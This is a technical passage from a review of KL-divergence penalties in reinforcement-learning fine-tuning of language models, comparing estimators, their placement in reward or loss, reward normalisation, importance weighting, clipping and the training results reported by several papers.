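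*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the division removes the size of the reward difference and leaves only the sign of r₁ − r₂. For larger groups, the paper studied a diversity bonus, which, like a KL penalty, depends on the policy's own behaviour. In groups of four, the division moved the predicted end point of training from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. The division can therefore change where a policy settles as well as how fast it gets there.

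The same is true of the KL penalty. In the earlier example, the prompt has one right and one wrong answer, equally likely under the reference, and β = 0.1. With k3 in the loss and no division by σ, the wrong answer keeps a probability of 4.8 percent. Dividing by σ lowers this to about 1.9 percent in groups of eight and 0.25 percent in very large ones. With the correct reverse-KL penalty, division by σ and very large groups, the reward and the penalty cannot balance for any β below about 1.5. As the wrong answer becomes rare, 1/σ grows faster than the log-ratio, so the wrong answer's probability falls to zero.

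*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes dividing by the rewards' standard deviation σ as a change of objective. With 0/1 rewards and large groups, the GRPO advantage is the gradient signal for 2 arcsin √p instead of for the pass rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so improvements count for more when p is near 0 or 1. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) reaches a compatible result by holding σ at its starting value and computing how far the optimum lies from the initial policy when β is large. With raw rewards, the leading term of the divergence is p(1 − p)/(2β²), so the optimum is furthest away on prompts of medium difficulty. With normalised rewards, it is 1/(2β²) on every prompt that the initial policy gets right only some of the time, which the paper presents as a useful adjustment for difficulty.

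Varying the KL weight with prompt difficulty could be useful even if β does not mean what the practitioner thinks it means. *ARES* does this deliberately. It sorts prompts into easy, medium and hard by how many of eight attempts succeed, and a controller adjusts the KL weight of each class towards its own target.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that if every answer in a group is correct, σ is zero and the reward gives no direction. With KL in the loss, such a group still contributes the penalty at its usual strength β, which pulls the policy gently back towards the reference. This is harmless, and arguably desirable, on a prompt the policy has mastered.

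### Four correct answers

Now put the KL in the reward and keep the division. Suppose a group has four correct answers with summed log-ratios of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their combined rewards are 1 − 2β, 1 − 4β, 1 − 6β and 1 − 8β, with a mean of 1 − 5β. The deviations from the mean are 3β, β, −β and −3β, and their standard deviation is

√((9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4) · β = √5 · β ≈ 2.24β.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels β, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether β is 0.1 or 0.001. Without a KL penalty, a group with two right and two wrong answers has advantages of +1 and −1. A group whose answers all get the same reward before the penalty therefore produces an update as large as one whose rewards vary the most.

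At β = 0.001 the intended advantages were 0.003, 0.001, −0.001 and −0.003, and dividing by σ multiplied them by about 450. If one of the four answers had been wrong, σ would have been about 0.43 and the multiplier only 2.3, so the penalty would have been nearly 200 times weaker.

Most implementations add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The constant helps only when β times the spread of the log-ratios is about as small as the constant itself. In the example, a constant of 0.0001 reduces the advantages by 4 percent at β = 0.001.

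The size of the drift cancels along with β. If the four log-ratios were 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the advantages would be the same, unless the standard deviation became so small that the constant added to it mattered. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this one therefore does not weaken as the policy approaches the reference. It also favours short answers in tied groups. At 0.01 nats per token, log-ratios of 2, 4, 6 and 8 correspond to answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and the update raises the probability of the shortest and lowers that of the longest at full strength. The same happens when all four answers are wrong. Tied groups become more common as training succeeds. At a pass rate of 90 percent, 43 percent of groups of eight are entirely correct.

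None of this affects mixed groups much. Their σ comes almost entirely from the reward, and it divides the reward and the penalty alike, so the balance between them stays at β. This is closer to the stated objective than the βσ that results from putting the penalty in the loss. In very large groups, the expected update points along the true gradient of J on each prompt. But it doesn't shrink near the optimum, because the combined rewards become equal there, σ approaches zero, and dividing by σ magnifies the small differences that remain. This happens most often when every answer in a group is correct.

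### The evidence for a collapse

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* analyses this configuration and also tried it. With D for the summed log-ratio, it gives the variance of the combined reward as

p(1 − p) − 2βCov(R, D) + β²Var(D).

At p = 1 the first two terms vanish and the standard deviation is β times the spread of D, as in the example above. The paper objects, without singling out tied groups, that dividing the penalty by σ gives it the wrong weight relative to the objective 2 arcsin √p − βKL, by a factor of 2 at a pass rate of one half and about 10 at 99 percent. That holds if the arcsine is the intended objective. To maximise mean reward minus βKL, it is better to divide the reward and the penalty by the same σ, at least in mixed groups.

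The experiments used GRPO on mathematics with groups of five, starting from Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. Training collapsed on all three models with the KL in the reward, but not with the KL in the loss or with no KL. This is good evidence that combining GRPO with KL in the reward is dangerous. The tied-group effect is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't establish it because the two placements also differ in estimator and in how they assign the penalty to tokens. Running the same configuration without the division by σ would separate these explanations.

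The paper also rejects normalising separately at each token position. Responses differ in length, so the mean and standard deviation at late positions are computed from only a few responses, which makes the advantages there erratic.

The paper's own method computes the GRPO advantage from the reward alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token onwards. The penalty is again proportional to β, and it includes later tokens. Because only the reward is divided by σ, the penalty's effective coefficient relative to the raw reward is again βσ. The penalty also has no baseline. For a k3 version, the paper tested a baseline equal to the average KL per token times the number of tokens left in the response. With reverse KL, subtracting it lowered Pass@16 on MATH500 from 84.8 to 68.3 percent but raised it on AIME25 from 11.8 to 19.9 percent. A possible explanation given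 in the paper is that the baseline was too coarse. Another possibility is that the baseline was invalid because the number of tokens left depends on the current token and what the policy writes after it. This baseline also removes much of the penalty on long responses.

### Leaving out the division, or dividing over the batch

The simplest repair is to omit the division by the standard deviation. *AIS* (Zhou, Shao et al., 2026), a study of reinforcement learning with low-precision sampling, uses mean-centred advantages to avoid the bias from a standard deviation that varies by prompt. It keeps the KL in the loss, where omitting the division makes β nearly the same on every prompt. With KL in the reward, omitting the division also removes the amplification in tied groups.

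Other methods, described by Liu and colleagues, divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, and a second version subtracts each group's mean first. When the KL is in the reward, both the subtraction and the division apply to the combined reward.

The next table applies several rules to the four correct answers, with the KL in the reward except in the last row. For the batch rule, the batch in this example has one other group of four answers, two right and two wrong, all with the same KL. The batch standard deviation is then about 0.35.

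| Rule | Log-ratio 2, β = 0.001 | Log-ratio 8, β = 0.001 | Log-ratio 2, β = 0.01 | Log-ratio 8, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean and group σ (GRPO) | 1.34 | −1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | 0.003 | −0.003 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 0.004 | −0.004 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Group mean, then batch σ | 0.0085 | −0.0085 | 0.085 | −0.085 |
| GRPO on the reward, KL subtracted afterwards | −0.002 | −0.008 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

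In every row but the first, the advantages grow in proportion to β. At β = 0.001, REINFORCE++ without the group mean would give all four answers an advantage of about 0.57 because they score above the batch average. The KL would create differences of only around 0.01 between them. The shared part of the advantage adds noise but contributes almost nothing on average.

Using the batch standard deviation limits the amplification of the penalty in tied groups only if other groups have varied rewards. If one group in a hundred is half right and the rest are tied, the batch σ drops to about 0.05, and dividing by it multiplies the penalty by 20. If every group in the batch is tied, σ is 2.24β again and the full amplification returns. This could happen late in training on an easy set of prompts, or in very small batches.

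Dividing by the batch standard deviation, σ, also changes the strength of a KL penalty in the loss. *C-GRPO* (2026) subtracts each group's mean reward, divides by σ and adds a per-token KL loss. The effective coefficient is then βσ, which is the same for every prompt in a batch but changes over the run. If σ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as the policy improves on its prompts, the penalty becomes four times weaker relative to the reward, with no change to β. With KL in the reward, the same fall in σ would not change the balance between reward and penalty, and would act like a higher learning rate.

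Some pipelines discard tied groups. *ARES* drops prompts whose average reward is below 0.01 or above 0.99. This would also protect a GRPO run with KL in the reward, provided the filter uses the task reward. A filter that drops groups with zero variance in the combined reward would keep the four correct answers, because their log-ratios differ. Discarding a prompt also removes the penalty on it, so on prompts the policy has mastered, only effects carried over from other prompts through the shared weights can pull it back towards the reference.

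## Reused samples, importance weights and clipping

The gradients derived so far assume that every sample comes from the current policy. Generating responses is slow, so most systems sample a large batch, split it into mini-batches and take several optimiser steps on it. After the first step, the samples come from an older policy, written π_old. Systems that generate and train at the same time use even older samples.

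PPO corrects for this with an importance weight, w = π/π_old. For any quantity f, weighting samples from π_old by w gives the average over samples from π:

E_old[w f] = Σ π_old (π/π_old) f = Σ π f = E_π[f].

PPO's loss contains the term −wA, where w is the importance weight and A is the advantage. Since ∇w = w∇log π, differentiating this term gives −wA∇log π, the negative of the importance-weighted policy gradient. A KL penalty in the reward is part of A, so w multiplies it too, but most implementations don't apply w to a penalty added to the loss as a separate term.

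### The penalty frozen at sampling

The weight corrects which responses the average covers, but it doesn't update the penalty's value. *From Estimation to Optimization*, a blog post on the work of Liu and colleagues, points out that PPO-based RLHF computes k1 when it generates the batch, as log π_old − log π_ref, and treats that number as part of the reward from then on. Its average under the current policy is

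E_π[log(π_old/π_ref)] = E_π[log(π/π_ref)] − E_π[log(π/π_old)] = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_old).

The frozen penalty is too small by KL(π‖π_old), which measures how far the policy has moved since sampling. If we ignore clipping, the updates on that batch maximise J(π) + βKL(π‖π_old), the stated objective plus a bonus for moving away from the sampling policy.

At the first update, π equals π_old, so the extra divergence and its gradient are zero. After that, the error in the gradient grows faster than the error in the value. In the two-response example with an even reference, suppose the batch came from a policy at 0.9/0.1 and the policy has since moved to 0.95/0.05. The true KL is 0.495 and the frozen penalty averages 0.478, which is 3 percent less. The gradient of the frozen penalty with respect to A's logit is 0.104 instead of 0.140, which is 25 percent too small.

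On the first batch of a run, π_old is the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero and a penalty in the reward does nothing, however many updates use that batch. A penalty in the loss starts to act at the second update.

With the KL penalty frozen at its value under π_old, the objective is an average of fixed numbers. It is therefore linear in the policy's probabilities, and its maximum puts all the probability on one response. Reusing a batch indefinitely would push the policy towards that maximum if nothing else limited it. A fresh batch updates the penalty. If π_old is already the intended optimum, R − β log(π_old/π_ref) is the same for every response, so the frozen objective's gradient is zero. Freezing the penalty therefore doesn't move the intended optimum, and mainly affects the path towards it.

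Liu and colleagues recommend recomputing the log-ratio with the current policy in its numerator on every pass over the batch, while keeping π_old in the denominator of w. This removes the error. The code already computes the current log-probabilities for w, but it must also recompute the advantages from the new penalties, which is easy when the baseline is a group average and more awkward with a critic.

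### Losses without the weight

A penalty in the loss has the opposite fault. Automatic differentiation recomputes its gradient from the current policy at every update, but the average is over samples from π_old. The expected gradient is therefore E_old[g∇log π], where g is the factor from the on-policy table.

For k1 in the loss, g is 1. On-policy this gave pure noise, but the score function averages to zero only over the policy's own samples. Over older samples,

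E_old[∇log π] = −∇KL(π_old‖π),

so descending this loss increases the divergence from the sampling policy. The push is zero at the first update and grows as the policy moves, always in the direction of more movement.

The next table gives the gradient of each penalty with respect to A's logit, for a batch sampled at probabilities of 0.9/0.1 and a reference of 0.5/0.5. In one column the policy has moved further from the reference since sampling, and in the other it has moved back towards it.

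| Penalty | Policy now at 0.95/0.05 | Policy now at 0.85/0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient of reverse KL | 0.140 | 0.221 |
| k1 in the reward, frozen, weighted | 0.104 | 0.280 |
| k1 in the loss, no weight | −0.050 | 0.050 |
| k2 in the loss, no weight | 0.248 | 0.174 |
| k3 in the loss, no weight | 0.876 | 0.254 |
| k3 in the loss, weighted | 0.140 | 0.221 |
| k3 in the loss, weighted, stop-gradient on w | 0.450 | 0.350 |

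*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that k2 also becomes biased on older samples, though generally less than k1 or k3. The first column is consistent with this. In the second, k3 happens to have a smaller error than k2, because the error from using old samples partly cancels k3's on-policy error.

The unweighted k3 gradient is 0.876, more than six times the true gradient. Response B's probability has halved since sampling, so B appears in the batch twice as often as it would under the current policy, and k3 already gives B a factor of −9.

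Hongyu Zang warns that you can't simply move a penalty from the reward into the loss when the samples are off-policy, and concludes that the loss needs a KL computed over the whole vocabulary. That exact sum solves the problem at each prefix, since it involves no sampled token and so needs no importance weight. But putting an importance weight on the sampled token gives the same gradient on average and uses far less memory.

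### Weighting k3

Multiply k3 by w and differentiate, letting the gradient pass through both factors. With r = π_ref/π as before, ∇w = w∇log π and ∇k3 = (1 − r)∇log π, so

∇(w k3) = w k3 ∇log π + w(1 − r)∇log π

= w(r − 1 − log r + 1 − r)∇log π

= w log(π/π_ref)∇log π.

This is the gradient of k1 in the reward, with the correct weight and an up-to-date log-ratio, and it holds for every sample as well as on average. Differentiating the weight supplies the score-function term that k3 in the loss normally lacks. It is the earlier repair of using k3 in both places, written as one expression:

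```
ratio = exp(logp - logp_old)           # logp_old is a constant
log_r = logp_ref - logp
kl    = ratio * (exp(log_r) - 1 - log_r)
loss  = policy_loss + beta * kl.mean()
```

The gradient has to flow through `ratio`. With a stop-gradient there, the expected gradient is that of forward KL, as in the last row of the table. The weight therefore matters even when each batch gets a single update and w is always 1, because its derivative turns the forward-KL gradient into the reverse-KL one. In fully on-policy code, `logp_old` can be a stop-gradient copy of `logp`.

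The other two estimators benefit less, as they did when used in both places. Weighted k1 is unbiased but noisier, and weighted k2 is still biased.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's open-weight model, uses this form, multiplying each token's k3 by the token's importance weight. According to the paper, this makes the gradient unbiased, which removes systematic errors and helps training converge stably. The paper also attributes unstable training to the unweighted loss, which can push without bound to raise the probability of tokens that the policy produces much less often than the reference model does, making updates noisy and gradually degrading later samples.

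Suppose π_old and π_ref both give a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy has since reduced it to 0.001. The unweighted factor is 1 − 100 = −99. The weighted factor is 0.01 × log 0.01 = −0.046, and for this token it can never go below −0.37. The logarithm alone would give −4.6, so the weight makes the factor 100 times smaller. With the weight, this batch therefore does little to raise the probability of a token that the policy has almost stopped producing since sampling. This is correct for an average over the current policy, which would hardly ever produce that token.

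*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives this reasoning but does not report an experiment that changes only the KL estimate. It does report that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Its version of GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so β sets the same trade-off between reward and KL on every prompt.

"Unbiased" here refers to the estimate of the next-token divergence at a given prefix. The prefixes still come from π_old, and the loss still ignores a token's effect on later divergences. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased correction at token t would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to t, while GRPO, like PPO, uses only token t's ratio. *A Comedy of Estimators* says that weighted k1 or k3 in the loss gives the token-level gradient, and that none of the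 configurations it studies is unbiased for the whole sequence off-policy.

The reason for accepting this is that the product of the token ratios over a whole response is noisy. If the log of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the log of the product over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the log-ratios are also normally distributed, 100 responses weighted by this product carry about as much information as eight unweighted ones. Weighting by a single token's ratio loses almost no information.

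### Clipping and the lost pull

Importance weights don't limit how far the policy moves on one batch, so PPO also clips them. For each token it maximises

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip holds w between the two limits.

When a token has a ratio of 1.3, a limit of 1.2 and a positive advantage A, the clipped objective is 1.2A, a constant, so its gradient is zero. A KL penalty included in A therefore contributes no gradient, and neither does the reward. A penalty added separately to the loss still pushes the token's probability down.

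To put numbers on it, let β be 0.1 and let the token's log-ratio to the reference have been 0.5 at sampling. The table compares k1 in the reward with weighted k3 in the loss. The last two columns give the multiple of the score function that the update follows, so positive entries raise the token's probability. (Baselines and later tokens are left out.)

| Ratio now | Advantage from reward alone | KL in the reward | KL in the loss |
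|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.045 | 1.035 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0 | −0.099 |
| 1.3 | 0.03 | −0.026 | −0.099 |

The two placements nearly agree below the limit. In the middle row, clipping removes the reward's contribution in both placements, but the KL penalty in the loss still contributes −0.1 × 1.3 × (0.5 + log 1.3) = −0.099.

The bottom row shows that clipping doesn't always disable a penalty in the reward. The penalty outweighs the reward in that row, so the combined advantage is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, the minimum picks the unclipped term, and the token is still pushed down. Clipping removes the penalty only when the combined advantage would have pushed the token up. The token's own term then can't pull its probability back after an overshoot, for instance when updates on other tokens have raised it through the shared weights. With the penalty in the loss, the KL term pulls the probability back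 until the ratio falls below the limit and the reward acts again. The same β therefore restrains a heavily clipped run more when the penalty is in the loss.

Liu and colleagues give a general off-policy correction for KL losses. They replace the loss with the coefficient that multiplies the score function in its gradient, treat that coefficient as a constant, and then apply the importance weight w and clipping. One version subtracts the penalty from the reward and clips the result as a single term. The other clips the reward and the penalty separately, so the reward can have a looser upper limit than the penalty. They say clipping every token can be too conservative, so they also suggest computing and clipping w for the whole response.

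The two-term version needs a change of sign before use. As printed, it clips the penalty with the same minimum as the reward and then subtracts the result. PPO's minimum is conservative for a quantity that training maximises, but training minimises the penalty. At a ratio of 1.3 and a clipping limit of 1.2, if the log-ratio ρ is positive, the minimum of 1.3ρ and 1.2ρ is 1.2ρ. This is a constant, so the penalty stops lowering the probability of a token that is overproduced and has just become more common. If ρ is negative, the minimum is the unclipped 1.3ρ, and the penalty keeps raising the probability of a token that has already passed the limit. Taking the maximum instead, or clipping −βρ as if it were an advantage, fixes both cases.

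*DeepSeek-V3.2* leaves the KL term outside the clipping altogether.

### Regularized Policy Gradient

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* makes the same diagnosis of GRPO. GRPO's objective subtracts a k3 term estimated on samples from π_old without an importance weight, so its gradient generally differs from the gradient of the intended objective. The paper corrects the estimate by using importance-weighted k3, and builds a family of methods on it called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG).

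RPG interprets k3 as an unnormalised KL divergence, which also compares quantities that don't sum to one. For two such quantities p and q, it is

Σ p log(p/q) + Σ (q − p).

The second sum corrects for a difference in total mass. Each term of the divergence equals p times k3, so the average of k3 under p is exactly this divergence. Because probabilities sum to one, the correction is zero, and the unnormalised and ordinary divergences have the same value and gradient. This explains why k3 averages to the ordinary divergence, but the unweighted loss still has a different gradient.

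RPG also changes the KL penalty's reference to π_old, and resets π_old to the current policy after a set number of steps or when a running average of the KL passes a threshold. The old log-probabilities can be stored with the samples, so only the current policy has to stay in memory. Each loss below is added to −wR.

| Penalty | Loss term | Factor on ∇log π |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | βw log w | βw(log w + 1) |
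| Unnormalised reverse KL | β(w log w − w) | βw log w |
| Forward KL | −β log π | −β |
| Unnormalised forward KL | β(w − log w − 1) | β(w − 1) |

The forward-KL term has no importance weight on its logarithm because the samples already come from π_old, the distribution that forward KL averages over. The unnormalised versions have the same expected gradients as the ordinary ones but less noise near the start, when w is close to 1. When w is exactly 1, the unnormalised versions multiply the score function by zero on every sample, while the ordinary versions multiply it by β or −β, which adds noise because the score function is zero only on average.

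The unnormalised reverse-KL term also corrects a frozen penalty in the reward by adding the KL(π‖π_old) that the penalty leaves out. If both use the same β, their factors on each sample add up to βw log(π/π_ref), so the advantages don't need to be recomputed. Where clipping applies, it would still remove the frozen penalty's part.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on 13,900 mathematics problems for 400 steps, with responses in an 8,000-token context. The baselines were GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant without the KL penalty. The table gives percent accuracy on two editions of the AIME mathematics competition, averaged over 32 responses per problem, at the end of training and at the best point during it. The stop-gradient versions treat each sample's factor as a constant and multiply it by log π, while the others differentiate the loss directly.

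| Method | AIME24, last | AIME24, best | AIME25, last | AIME25, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 44.0 | 33.5 | 40.6 |
| DAPO | 54.4 | 57.4 | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| RPG, forward KL | 59.4 | 61.8 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| RPG, reverse KL | 45.4 | 52.6 | – | – |
| RPG, forward KL, stop-gradient | 59.1 | 59.6 | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| RPG, reverse KL, stop-gradient | 57.1 | 57.8 | 50.7 | 52.1 |

The paper's two AIME25 figures for the directly differentiated reverse-KL run contradict each other, because the last score is higher than the best. The advertised six-point gain over DAPO is the difference between 50.7 and 44.7, but the gain is 4.7 points when each method is measured at its best point. The best AIME25 score is also higher than the 47 percent the paper gives for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model.

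RPG is competitive in these results, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the importance weight on the KL. RPG also used DAPO's prompt filtering, its penalty for overlong answers and its clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28, while GRPO had limits of 0.2 on both sides. RPG had a moving reference as well, and no run added only the weight to GRPO. The two reverse-KL versions have the same expected gradient before clipping, yet they finished nearly 12 points apart on AIME24, so clipping or chance variation between runs can matter at least as much as the importance weight.

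Clipping in RPG acts on an advantage that already includes the penalty. With reverse KL, this advantage is R − b − β log w, so the penalty is lost above the clipping limit, as described for PPO. For negative advantages, a second bound caps the size of the term when w is very large. According to the paper, clipping adds some bias but reduces variance.

### When the sampler is a different program

Even before the first update, the samples may come from a different policy than the one the trainer computes. Fast inference engines use their own numerical routines, and often lower precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities with the same weights. We write μ for the distribution that produced the samples.

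With μ in place of π_old, the frozen-penalty identity becomes

E_π[log(μ/π_ref)] = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖μ).

If the code computes the penalty from the engine's logged probabilities, the penalty is too small from the start. If the trainer recomputes π_old and also uses it for the weight, the penalty's initial values are right, but the weight is 1 and does not correct for the mismatch. Using the engine's probability in the weight's denominator and the trainer's own probabilities in the log-ratio to the reference avoids both problems. Weighted k3 does this when `logp_old` comes from the engine.

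*DeepSeek-V3.2* takes its old probabilities from the inference framework, so its measure of policy divergence includes the effects of both stale weights and differences between the inference and training engines. When a response has a negative advantage and the average of log(π_old/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold, training drops the response's reward term but keeps its KL term. DeepSeek found that this stabilised some otherwise unstable runs, and argues that very off-policy mistakes can mislead the model.

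Mixture-of-experts models route each token through a few of many subnetworks. A small numerical difference between the sampling program and the trainer can send the same token to different subnetworks and change its probability abruptly. To prevent this, DeepSeek also records the routes chosen during sampling and forces the trainer to use them, which it calls crucial for stability.

Sampling settings can cause a larger mismatch. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. The trainer's policy still gives some probability to the excluded tokens, and no importance weight can correct for tokens that never appear. DeepSeek stores the set of allowed tokens at each position and restricts the trainer's policy to that set.

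An implementer who does this should restrict the reference to the same tokens before computing the KL. Otherwise, rescaling the policy's probabilities to sum to one raises each log-ratio by up to −log 0.95, or about 0.051 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that could add 51 nats of apparent divergence between two identical models, and a KL penalty in the reward would then discourage long answers.

### KLPO: a penalty anchored at the sampler

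Importance weights become extreme as samples age, and clipping them biases the update. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, September 2026) proposes KLPO, whose objective avoids both problems by penalising divergence from μ itself. Zhang was also lead author on the RPG paper.

For whole responses, the objective E_π[R] − βKL(π‖μ) has the familiar exponential optimum, with μ as the reference. Taking logarithms gives one equation per response:

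β log(π*/μ) = R − c,

where c is a constant for the prompt. KLPO fits this equation by least squares on the sampler's responses. Define the residual e = β log(π/μ) − R + c. The loss is e²/(2β), and its gradient is

E_μ[e∇log π].

With the sign changed for a loss, the importance-weighted gradient of the same objective is E_μ[(π/μ)e∇log π], where μ is the sampling policy and e is the residual. KLPO leaves out the weight π/μ, so there is nothing to clip. If a response has become 20 times more likely since sampling, the weighted method multiplies its residual by 20, while KLPO uses only the logarithm of the ratio, which is about 3.0.

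Dropping the importance weight biased the k2 loss above, but it need not bias KLPO. Since e equals β log(π/π*), KLPO's loss is β times k2, with the target π* in place of the reference. This loss reaches its minimum of zero at π* whatever distribution the samples come from, as long as they cover every response and the model can represent π*. In an ordinary run, the reward term is weighted and the k2 penalty is not, which shifts the point where they balance. KLPO puts the reward inside the square, so dropping the weight removes it from both the reward and the penalty. If the model cannot represent π*, the two methods generally settle on different policies.

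The constant c is hard to compute because it involves an average of exp(R/β) over all responses. Zhang replaces it with the value that minimises the loss for the current policy, and the loss then becomes 1/(2β) times the variance of R − β log(π/μ). Estimating that variance requires several responses to the same prompt, or outside information about c.

The token-level version avoids this. It subtracts from each token's score function the average score function under the sampler, then weights the result by R − β log(π/μ), where R is the final reward and π/μ is that token's own ratio. The average is zero on-policy, but off-policy it is the quantity that made k1 in the loss push the policy away from its samples, so subtracting it removes that push. This version needs only one response per prompt and no critic.

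The average requires the sampler's full next-token distribution at each position, or at least one extra token drawn independently from it. Keeping only the most likely tokens takes less memory but makes the average inexact. Dividing each response's loss by its length also makes the derivation invalid.

KLPO penalizes distance from the policy that sampled the current round's responses, so over many rounds the policy can keep moving away from the starting model, π₀. If each round reaches its optimum over whole responses and the next round samples from the result, the policy after n rounds is proportional to π₀exp(nR/β), where R is the reward. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as a fixed penalty towards π₀ with β = 0.1, and later rounds move further from π₀. RPG's reverse-KL version with a moving reference has the same property.

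The frozen penalty can supply the missing anchor. If the response-level reward is R − β log(μ/π_ref), the target becomes

μ exp((R − β log(μ/π_ref))/β) / Z = π_ref exp(R/β) / Z,

which is the optimum of the original objective J, with μ cancelled out. This also helps when a batch mixes samples from several old policies. Zhang notes that each sampler version defines its own target, so training settles on a compromise that depends on how old the samples are. With the frozen penalty included, every version has the same response-level target. (The cancellation doesn't carry over to the token-level version, whose target depends on how the sampler would continue each response.)

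Zhang leaves large-scale empirical evaluation to future work, so the case for KLPO is so far mathematical. Errors in the logged probabilities remain a practical risk because they shift the log-ratios that KLPO fits.

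## What controlled training runs found

Three papers trained language models with different versions of the KL penalty while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. All three used mathematics problems with automatically checked answers.

*A Comedy of Estimators* reports the largest set of runs. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 250 steps on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition questions. They tried k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, for about 30 settings in total. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt, answers of up to 1,024 tokens and one update per batch.

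Liu and colleagues always kept the penalty in the loss. They compared k1, k2, k3 and no penalty on Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, in eight runs of about 200 steps each. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt on 7,300 problems, set β to 0.5, and rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers.

Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH problems with four responses per prompt. They compared runs with k1 or k3 in the loss to runs with the correct gradient, and plotted the training reward against the measured KL of whole responses.

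### k3 in the reward collapsed

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, training with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely on both models at every β tested. Lowering β from 1 to 0.05 didn't prevent the collapse.

A likely reason is that k3 can be very large on rare tokens. If the reference makes a token 100 times more likely than the policy does, k3 for that token is 100 − 1 − log 100 = 94.4. Even at β = 0.05, this subtracts 4.7 from the reward of a response that gets only 1 for a correct answer, whereas k1 would have added 0.23. As in the two-response example, the update with k3 then makes an already rare token rarer.

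When the code applies k3 token by token, both placements contain the same forward-KL term, with opposite signs. Training was stable when that term pulled the policy towards the reference and collapsed when it pushed the policy away. The paper also offers a more general explanation of instability, that an update that isn't the gradient of any objective may not settle near an optimum, but this can't explain the difference between the two placements.

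### k1 in the loss was sometimes harmless

k1 in the loss has an expected gradient of zero, so it should behave like no penalty plus some noise. The runs of Liu and colleagues with the 1.5-billion-parameter model fit this well. At β = 0.5, the training curves with k1 in the loss and with no penalty were nearly indistinguishable.

The 7-billion-parameter run also followed the unpenalised run at first. Late in training, its KL from the reference suddenly rose well above the other's, while reward and accuracy stayed broadly similar. Liu and colleagues attribute the jump to a large random fluctuation.

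The same penalty did more damage in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Llama training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen training was unstable at 0.3 and 1 according to the paper's text, although a figure caption lists 0.1 and 1. Where training was stable, accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. Tang and Munos report no instability, but k1 in the loss required more KL than the other methods to reach a given reward, regardless of β.

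The studies agree that k1 in the loss doesn't restrain the policy, but disagree about whether it does harm. The nominal values of β can't explain the disagreement by themselves, because 0.5 was harmless on one Qwen model under GRPO and 0.3 was harmful on another under RLOO. The two values are on different scales, because GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation and RLOO doesn't. For a reward with two possible values and groups of eight, a β of 0.5 in GRPO acts like a β of 0.19 to 0.27 in RLOO with a 0/1 reward. (This is approximate, because the reward of Liu and colleagues also covered format.) That range lies between the 0.1 at which Qwen was stable under RLOO, according to the text, and the 0.3 at which it wasn't.

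The noise also matters more as the policy improves. Putting k1 in the loss lowers every advantage by β. At a pass rate of 90 percent, RLOO gives a correct answer an average advantage of 0.1 and a wrong answer −0.9. With β = 0.3, these become −0.2 and −1.2, so the update lowers the probability of even the correct answers. Over infinitely many samples, the effect of this shift would average out to zero, but a batch has only five responses to each prompt.

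Reusing samples makes the problem worse. When *A Comedy of Estimators* made four updates on each batch instead of one, k1 in the loss led to collapse on Qwen at every β. This fits the earlier derivation for older samples. k1 in the reward stayed stable with batches of 1,024 split into mini-batches of 256.

Some of the disagreement is probably chance. On Llama, k1 in the loss was unstable at β = 0.05 and stable at β = 0.1, the reverse of what one would expect if the damage simply grew with β. *A Comedy of Estimators* suggests that Qwen tolerates noise better than Llama, and Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen models. Distinguishing a real difference between models from chance would take several random seeds per setting. A single run in which k1 in the loss did no harm is weak evidence that it's safe, particularly because the 7-billion-parameter run looked normal for most of its length.

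### k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss

k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably, so *A Comedy of Estimators* compares them on final accuracy. The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and MATH². The out-of-domain tests were the college physics, chemistry and biology questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives the average relative advantage of k1 in the reward at β = 0.05.

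| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, so a 6.21 percent gain would raise a score of 50 to about 53. Averaging relative gains also gives the most weight to tasks with low scores, where a few points are a large percentage gain.

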